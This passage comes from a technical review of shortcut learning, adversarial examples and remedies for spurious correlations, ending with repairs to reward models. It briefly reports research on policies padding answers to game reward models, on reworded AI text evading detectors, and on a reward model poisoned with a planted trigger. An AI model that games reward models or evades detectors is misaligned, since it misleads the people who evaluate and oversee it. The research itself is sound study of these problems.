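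*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many brittle cues are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than shortcuts. If so, an evader could fool even a classifier that relies on the correct part of the animal, and removing shortcuts would not help.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found evidence that brittle cues are more like shortcuts. They made versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust or mainly brittle cues, then trained networks on them with methods that don't use labels, such as filling in missing parts of an image. They measured how well each network's internal features supported classification, compared with those of networks trained on the original images. In the worst case, networks trained on the robust version retained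 79.1% of the original performance, and those trained on the brittle version only 30.7%. Brittle cues seem to help networks fit labels but to help little with other kinds of training. Extracting these cues from classifiers trained on labels could have favoured that kind of training, but the researchers extracted the robust cues in a similar way.

Other explanations depend less on cues in the data. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a category with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural photographs of a category varied in only 10 to 20. The network's "cat" set therefore fills so much of the space that almost any photograph is close to it. Many images in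 the set look like noise, and no training example taught the network to reject them.

Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool, although even the most robust were far from the figure for humans. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust. But it suggests that an evader can exploit the space between training images as well as cues within them.

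*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they represent more features than they have dimensions, so changing one feature interferes with others. In toy models, changing the overlap between features changed robustness, and the reverse also held. In a larger image classifier, Gorton and Lewis tested only whether changing robustness changed the overlap.

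### Three kinds of search

Even when training, a policy and a human evader exploit the same weakness, they search for it in different ways:

| | Training a classifier | Training a policy against a classifier | Human evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what searches? | The learning algorithm | The policy's learning algorithm | A person, often with software |
| When? | Before the classifier is in use | After the classifier has been trained | Usually once the classifier is in use |
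| What can the search change? | The classifier's parameters | The outputs that the classifier judges | The evader's own inputs, at some cost |
| Does the true label change? | No, the examples are fixed | Sometimes, because an output may really improve | No, disguised spam is still spam |
| What evidence remains? | The data and the trained classifier, which developers can test | Outputs and scores, which don't show which accepted outputs are wrong | Altered inputs among ordinary ones, while earlier attempts may be hidden |

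All three can be cases of Goodhart's law, often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high measure also selects for error. Ordinary training does this when it selects a classifier whose score comes partly from cues that happen to work in the training data.

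In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. This happens when a policy pads its answers to get a higher score from a reward model.

The causal form arises when the designers' own actions change the relation, as would happen if a hospital relied on the pneumonia classifier to send asthmatic patients home. This failure comes from using the classifier's predictions, so it can occur without a policy or an evader.

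The adversarial form involves an agent with different goals. A spammer wants to deliver spam whether or not a filter exists, but a loan applicant who games a credit score responds to an incentive the bank created. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A policy could also fit this description, since it responds to a reward its developers set. However, the extremal form explains the padded answers without treating the policy as an agent.

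*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category may be too broad, and that it refers to agents while the other categories are mostly statistical. Manheim and Garrabrant's account partly supports this objection, since their agents cause harm through the other three forms. "Adversarial" therefore describes who is searching for a weakness in the classifier more than the weakness itself. For example, a spammer who adds ordinary words pushes messages into a range where word counts no longer indicate honest mail.

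The damage a weakness does still depends on who is searching for it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. A clinic encounters such gaps only as often as they occur among its patients, whereas an evader can look for one and use it repeatedly.

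### Adversarial training can increase reliance on shortcuts

If shortcuts and evasion had the same cause, making a classifier harder to evade should also reduce its reliance on shortcuts. Adversarial training tests this. It replaces the ordinary loss $L$ with the loss after the worst allowed change to each input:

$$\min_\theta \; E\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that this can increase reliance on shortcuts. They begin with a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from features $x$ with weights $\theta$. If the evader's change has a size of at most $\epsilon$, the largest possible error is

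$$|y - \theta \cdot x| + \epsilon \lVert \theta \rVert_q$$

where $q$ depends on how the size is measured. If the limit applies to the total (Euclidean) change, $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. If it applies to each feature separately, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Suppose a core cue and a shortcut have the same size and almost always agree, and an evader can change them by a total of at most $\epsilon$. If a model uses only the core cue, with a weight of 1, the evader can add $\epsilon$ to the error. A model that gives each cue a weight of 0.5 makes almost the same predictions, but the evader can add only $0.71\epsilon$ to its error, because the change has to be divided between two cues. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that uses the shortcut.

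Under a limit on each feature, the evader can change both cues fully, so splitting the weight between them brings no benefit. But if the shortcut is three times as large, a weight of 1/3 produces the same prediction, and the evader can add only $\epsilon/3$ to it. Large shortcuts are therefore attractive under either limit. Ordinary training also favours large cues, as Hermann and colleagues found, because they are easier to learn.

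Image backgrounds are large in this sense. Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. In one test, they measured how much accuracy fell when objects were placed on backgrounds from random categories instead of their own. Accuracy fell more than it did for the ordinary classifier in nine of the ten models trained against attacks with a limit on the total change to an image, and in five of the ten trained against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel. For one ResNet-50, the relative fall was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training.

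On Waterbirds, the gap between images where bird and background agreed and images where they didn't was larger for all ten models in the first group and six in the second than for the ordinary classifiers. The researchers trained only the final layer on these images, so the gap reflects features the networks had already learned from ImageNet. Adversarial training may also have suppressed the fine detail that helps distinguish birds, leaving the background as the best remaining cue.

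They also tested the classifiers on photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. The adversarially trained models lost more accuracy than their lower scores on ordinary photographs would explain. These models showed no such extra loss on blurred or noisy images, which kept their usual backgrounds.

These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that adversarial training corrects some errors on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training discourages cues that a small change can reverse, including some that nobody intended the classifier to use. Backgrounds and hospitals' metal markers are also unintended cues, but a change of a few brightness steps can't reverse them, for example by turning a lake into a forest.

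### Removing a shortcut may not make evasion harder

Removing a shortcut prevents evasion that depends on it. If a classifier ignores source tags, adding one to an image of a car can't make it label the car a horse. But removing the shortcut doesn't necessarily make the classifier resistant to other changes, as Nakkiran's black and white images show.

Moayeri and colleagues found a case where a shortcut made evasion harder. They tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly, mostly red for five categories and mostly green for the other five. As the tint became a better predictor of the category, accuracy on attacked images rose by up to four times as much as accuracy on unattacked images. The tint was related to category in the same way in the test images as in the training images, so it gave the classifier an extra clue that the attack had to overcome. If the colours were reversed in new images, the same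 clue would cause mistakes even without an attack.

Ilyas and colleagues made a broader attempt to remove brittle cues from the data. For each training image, they started with an unrelated image and changed it until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way. The resulting images contained mainly the cues that this network used. An ordinary classifier trained on them was harder to fool. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured accuracy at different limits on the change to each pixel value:

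| Training | No attack | Up to 3 steps | Up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, cleaned images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Cleaning the images helped against very small changes but hardly at all against somewhat larger ones. Crawford and colleagues found that the classifier had learned brittle cues again, apparently because the robust cues were partly made up of brittle ones. Cleaning the data therefore can't guarantee that a classifier will ignore brittle cues.

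### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text can fail in both ways, by accusing honest writers and by missing disguised AI text. Many rely on perplexity, which measures how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. For a text with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because language models often choose likely words. But a person with a limited vocabulary may do the same, so using low perplexity to identify AI-written text is a shortcut.

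*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven widely used detectors on human-written essays. The detectors were almost always right about 88 essays by American eighth-graders, but on average they wrongly flagged as AI-generated 61.22% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Of the TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

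The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, so the researchers also changed the wording. When they used ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though the essays now contained some AI-written text. This is strong evidence that word choice affected the results. When they used ChatGPT to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them. That result is harder to interpret, because the detectors could also have been correctly detecting ChatGPT's involvement.

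Rewording also helped AI-written text escape detection. After ChatGPT revised its own college admission essays once, the detection rate fell from as much as 100% to at most 13%. Any reader could see these edits, unlike the tiny pixel changes in adversarial examples, but the correct label was still "AI-written".

Suppose a teacher receives 90 honest essays from non-native writers and 10 reworded AI essays. At these rates, the average detector would flag about 55 of the honest essays, and even the best result would catch only about one of the AI essays. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from different kinds of essay. They also describe 2023 detectors and GPT-3.5 text, so they shouldn't be taken as estimates for current detectors. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), repeats the same figures rather than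 reporting a new test.

Changing the threshold can't solve both problems. If a detector flags only texts with very low perplexity, it will wrongly flag fewer non-native writers, but AI text will need less rewording to pass. A detector that used a better cue than perplexity could avoid both errors. Honest writers would benefit as long as the cue remained fair to them, but people trying to evade the detector could start looking for ways to alter that cue in their text.

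## What reduces exploitation, and at what cost?

Developers who want a classifier to ignore a shortcut can change the data, the objective or the part of the model that makes the final decision. Which change works depends largely on what they already know about the shortcut.

Researchers usually compare remedies by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and three larger data sets. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair. Gender is the shortcut, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI (also called MNLI), a set of sentence pairs, negative words such as "never" suggest that the two sentences contradict each other. In CivilComments, a mention of a group such as women or Muslims suggests that an online comment is toxic.

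### Balancing the groups

If developers have labeled the shortcut feature in every training example, they can balance the data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Subsampling keeps the same number of examples from each combination of label and shortcut feature. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 images, so subsampling leaves 224 of the original 4,795. Reweighting keeps every image but gives those from rarer groups more weight in training.

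Reweighting discards no data, but a large network can fit every training example. Once the loss on an example is close to zero, multiplying it by 20 changes almost nothing. The network can then use the shortcut for most images and memorise the exceptions, as Puli and colleagues' linear model did. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that larger networks had higher worst-group error with reweighting and lower worst-group error with subsampling.

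Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) changes the objective instead. It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; E[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid \text{group } g]$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm that keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. For each training example, it makes two updates, rescaling the weights to add up to 1 in between:

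$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta; x, y)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

If one group's loss is 1.2, another's is 0.2 and $\eta_q$ is 0.1, the harder group's weight grows by about 11% relative to the easier group's each time the algorithm processes one example from each.

Memorisation defeats this objective too, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group. On CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large parameters, which prevented a perfect fit, group DRO rose to 86.7% and ordinary training fell to 37.8%, so the improvement required both the penalty and group DRO. In a wider search over settings on Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% but lowered average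 accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%.

The researchers also tried specifying the wrong shortcut, replacing gender with "wearing lipstick" and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, still far higher than with ordinary training. But lipstick is a close stand-in for gender. Balancing hair colour against eyeglasses alone would have left blond men just as rare.

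Data with several shortcut cues is harder to balance, because each yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups. Ten cues and three labels make 3,072 groups, many of which may be empty. Ravuru and Srivastava instead balance the data for each cue separately, which takes only 60 groups, and then pool the selected examples. The pooled data may still be unbalanced, since examples chosen to balance one cue can upset the balance of another.

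### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer takes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers compute. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can learn the right features and still give them too little weight. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird was on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

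Their remedy keeps the earlier layers $\phi$, discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small set $D$ with equal numbers from each group:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(w \cdot \phi(x),\, y) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The penalty tends to remove unnecessary features from the new layer. Once the features have been computed, training the layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU), even with 1.2 million images.

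The Waterbirds network was pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain why it could recognise birds so well. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining, on images that paired an easy digit with a harder picture. Gradient starvation can therefore leave a network with usable core features, though not always. Retraining worked poorly when the digit always matched the label and the core task was distinguishing cars from trucks.

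Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks can discard important attributes before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy by selecting features from every layer. The balanced set also has to resemble the cases the classifier will be used on. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that last-layer retraining did much worse on coloured digits when the examples within the rare group changed. If developers balance the wrong cue, or only one of several, the new layer can again rely on the others.

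### Training again on the first model's errors

Recording the shortcut for every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a first model's mistakes to find the exceptions. They train an ordinary classifier briefly and collect the set $E$ of training examples it gets wrong. They then train a new classifier that counts each of those examples $\lambda$ times:

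$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

On Waterbirds, $E$ contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. They made up 19.1% of $E$ but only 1.2% of the training data.

The method still needs some group labels, because Liu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and the length of the first training run by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Choosing them by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. A few labels can be enough, since 119 validation images worked as well as the full set on Waterbirds, but someone must know what to label. If there are several shortcuts, the first model's errors may reveal only the one it used most, and the new classifier could rely on another.

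Kirichenko and colleagues collected the following worst-group accuracies in 2022:

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Subsampling | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not given |
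| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

In the Waterbirds validation set, half the birds of each kind appear on each background, so the set contains unusually many exceptions to the typical pairing of bird and background. This favours last-layer retraining, which learns from those exceptions directly.

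The table also understates how well ordinary training can do. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. With this tuning, ordinary training reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 75.6% for Just Train Twice. Averaged over the four data sets, ordinary training scored 73.5%, Just Train Twice 74.1%, subsampling 78.8% and group DRO 80.5%. Subsampling was also about seven times faster than group DRO.

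Without group labels in the validation data, the average for ordinary training fell by 15.6 percentage points. Much of the benefit of knowing the shortcut therefore comes from choosing the right settings and when to stop training, whatever the objective.

### Rules that hold in every environment

Developers who can't name the shortcut may still have data from several sources, such as different hospitals. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) looks for features $\Phi$ that allow one classifier $w$ to be the best possible in every environment $e$:

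$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_e R_e(w, \Phi), \qquad \text{where } R_e(w, \Phi) \le R_e(v, \Phi) \text{ for every environment } e \text{ and every classifier } v$$

Here $R_e(w, \Phi)$ is the average loss in environment $e$ when the classifier $w$ uses the features $\Phi$. Suppose a sign of disease gives the right answer for 75% of patients at each of two hospitals, while a scanner mark is right for 90% at one and 80% at the other. A classifier that uses the mark should be 90% confident at the first hospital and 80% at the second, so no single rule is best at both. A classifier that uses the sign of disease should be 75% confident at both, so the sign passes the test.

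If the mark were right for 90% of patients at both hospitals, it would pass too. If there are several shortcuts, each must vary between the environments to be detected, and dividing the data by the wrong attribute won't reveal any of them.

There may also be more than one stable rule. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a case with two stable rules, where the rule that does better in every training environment does worse in use. In practice, training replaces the stability constraint with a penalty, and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a classifier can have a penalty close to zero and still behave like an ordinarily trained classifier on data that differ enough from the training data.

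Experimental results are also discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods for handling new environments, under the same conditions. Carefully tuned ordinary training performed as well as any of them.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* that the attribute people have labelled may not be the shortcut a model uses. They instead look for agreement among several representations of the same examples, and report better worst-group accuracy on seven benchmarks covering images, text, speech and medical scans.

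Progress in the field is hard to measure because many comparisons reuse old results. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) gives the same four figures for Just Train Twice as the original 2021 paper. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) copies published results where possible instead of rerunning the methods. Idrissi and colleagues showed that a difference in tuning can affect results more than a difference in method.

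In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) reran several older methods, training every classifier from scratch and using no group labels, even to choose settings. Just Train Twice, which retrains on errors, reached a worst-group accuracy of 42.1% on CelebA, compared with 50.5% for ordinary training. On Camelyon, a collection of tumour slides, its accuracy at a new hospital was 65.8%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary training. Retraining on errors can therefore do harm when developers don't know which group to protect.

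### Generative classifiers

The main purpose of Li and colleagues' study was to test generative classifiers. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a shortcut separates the labels. A generative one learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the input given the label, and then chooses the label that best explains the input:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \; p_\theta(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

A generative classifier must model both the bird and the water in a photograph of a waterbird, because predicting the background perfectly still leaves a large loss on the rest of the image.

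For text, the researchers put a label marker before each comment and trained a language model to predict the words that followed. To classify a comment, the model calculates the comment's probability after each possible marker. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. The classifier adds noise to the image, tries to remove it under each label, and picks the label with the smallest error.

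They tested the approach on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, Camelyon and FMoW, a collection of satellite images. The hard test measured accuracy in the worst group, at a new hospital for Camelyon, or in the worst region at a later date for FMoW:

| Data set | Ordinary classifier, usual test | Generative classifier, usual test | Ordinary classifier, hard test | Best of the older remedies, hard test | Generative classifier, hard test |
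|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on every hard test, though on CelebA it was only slightly better than balancing the two labels. On CivilComments it gained eight points in the worst group but lost almost eleven on the usual test. Its 79.4% on Waterbirds is well below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with a pretrained network and group labels.

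Some of the Waterbirds gain came from pretraining. The diffusion models worked on images compressed by a network that had been trained on other pictures. With a simple compression method fitted only to Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 61.7%, still nearly double the ordinary classifier's. On Camelyon, the simple method did better than the pretrained network.

The researchers also tested other explanations for the gains. Larger ordinary image classifiers did no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, they trained a network of the same size and design to predict the text without its label, then the label from the text. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, about the same as without the text-prediction task. Modelling the text helped only when the model did so separately for each label.

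A linear example shows which cues such a classifier prefers. Suppose the core cue averages $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the label, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The shortcut is $+B$ or $-B$ and matches the label 90% of the time. A linear generative classifier weights each cue by the difference between its two class averages divided by its variance within a class. At their typical values, the cues contribute

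$$\text{core: } \frac{2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{shortcut: } \frac{1.6B}{0.36B^2}\times B \approx 4.4$$

The shortcut's size cancels out, whereas in the first step of logistic regression it counted twice. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the core cue contributes about 89 and the shortcut hardly matters. With $\sigma = 0.6$, the core cue contributes only 5.6, and the classifier misclassifies about 37% of the exceptions.

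Li and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. When the core cue was reliable, the generative classifier made almost no use of the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, but when the cue was noisier, it did worse than logistic regression on both common and rare cases. The method needs no list of shortcuts and can handle several, but only if the core cue is more consistent than they are. Pneumonia would not meet this condition, because it varies more from one X-ray to the next than a hospital's metal marker does.

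Training took two or three days on a single GPU, but the larger computational burden is in classification. Classifying one Waterbirds image required 100 noisy copies for each of two labels, or 200 passes through a network with 395 million parameters, whereas an ordinary classifier makes one pass through a network with 26 million. Li and colleagues call the compute currently required impractically high, especially for diffusion models. Classifying text takes only one pass per label.

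### Repairing reward models

A generative classifier has to account for the whole input. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to reward models by measuring how well a response accounts for its prompt. They treat a response as a combination of the prompt's intention and features unrelated to the prompt, such as padding. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the response, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each so that it learns what the responses to a prompt have in common.

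Let $s$ be the reconstruction error, which is high when a response reveals little about its prompt. For a preferred response $A$ and a rejected response $B$, the reward model's loss becomes

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_A - r_B) + k(s_A - s_B)]}}$$

The reward must now offset the error term to fit the same preferences, so the trained reward is approximately the ordinary reward minus $ks$.

Lu and colleagues' method raised a nine-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8% on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. A rival method that adds training pairs with altered features reached 85.9%, but did better on a smaller model. Given longer and shorter versions of the same answer, the ordinary reward model favored one length in about three quarters of pairs, while the new model chose almost evenly.

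Lu and colleagues' method doesn't require developers to list the shortcuts, but it assumes that the shortcuts are unrelated to the prompt. Flattery that echoes a user's opinion violates this assumption, and repeating words from the question could make the prompt easier to reconstruct. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reward answers that are on topic but false. It also lowered accuracy on safety questions from 89.7% to 88.2%, because a proper refusal can look off topic. This happened even though they had switched off the extra term for the most extreme 7% of training pairs to limit the problem.

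*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead adjusts a reward model after training, using a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites the model's internal activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The features that respond to an irrelevant change in the text are then easier to separate from the rest.

The researchers altered pairs of responses by rewording them or adding stock phrases, without changing which response was better. For one deliberately poisoned model, they also used a planted trigger. They kept only pairs where the change had reversed a correct preference, so the unrepaired models got none of the altered pairs right. Then they tried two repairs. Feature steering suppresses the features that the changes activate most. Residual correction leaves the model alone and adds a learned adjustment to its reward:

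$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + w \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(z(x,y)) + b$$

where $z$ is the list of features and LayerNorm puts them on a common scale. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to restore the right order on altered pairs while keeping the adjustment close to zero on unaltered ones.

Across four reward models and two data sets, residual correction restored 81% to 100% of the preferences that stock phrases had reversed. It restored only 21% to 82% of those reversed by rewording, probably because rewording spreads its effect over many features. The repaired models still ranked 85% to 100% of unaltered pairs correctly. Steering worked better against the planted trigger on one data set, where it restored 95% of preferences and residual correction restored 21%. But steering had larger side effects, and one model's score on a general benchmark fell from 83% to below 60%.

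This repair requires examples of the change that causes the problem. The main experiments used a separately fitted adjustment for each kind of change, and an adjustment for stock phrases may do nothing about length. Neither study trained a policy against its repaired reward model. Lu and colleagues came closest by choosing the best of eight responses, but that is a much weaker search than training.

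### When the label is at fault

None of these methods changes the label. In the health-cost case, group DRO would have trained the model to predict cost equally well for Black and White patients, which the product already did. Looking for a stable rule across hospitals would also have failed if poor access to care lowered spending at all of them. A generative classifier would have learned what expensive patients look like. The manufacturer's change of label worked because it changed what the model was trained to predict.

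Retraining on errors can amplify random labelling mistakes. Suppose 10,000 training images include 500 correctly labelled images where the shortcut fails and 300 ordinary images with the wrong label. A first model that relies on the shortcut will misclassify all 800 according to their labels. If each of these appears 20 times in the new training set, the share of wrong labels rises from 3% to 24%. Last-layer retraining is safer if people have carefully checked the small balanced set it uses, but it will reproduce any mistake the checkers share.

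### Better data or better algorithms?

Some of this evidence suggests that developers should improve their data rather than change the algorithm. Subsampling discards more than 95% of the Waterbirds dataset but beats ordinary training on the full set. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), ordinary training on a selected tenth of the data outperformed specialised methods on three of four image benchmarks. On the fourth, Waterbirds, a method that uses group labels did slightly better.

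The useful data are the cases where the shortcut and the label disagree. These results don't support collecting more data like the existing training data, a habit Idrissi and colleagues question.

Better algorithms still help when examples that break the shortcut are scarce or when discarding data would hurt accuracy. On MultiNLI, Idrissi and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy was 78.0% with group DRO and 68.9% with subsampling. For a known shortcut, a sensible order is to collect or label some exceptions, try subsampling and last-layer retraining because they take little compute, and use group DRO if they fall short. When nobody knows the shortcut, advice to collect better data is hard to follow, and a generative classifier may be worth the extra compute if there are few cases to classify.
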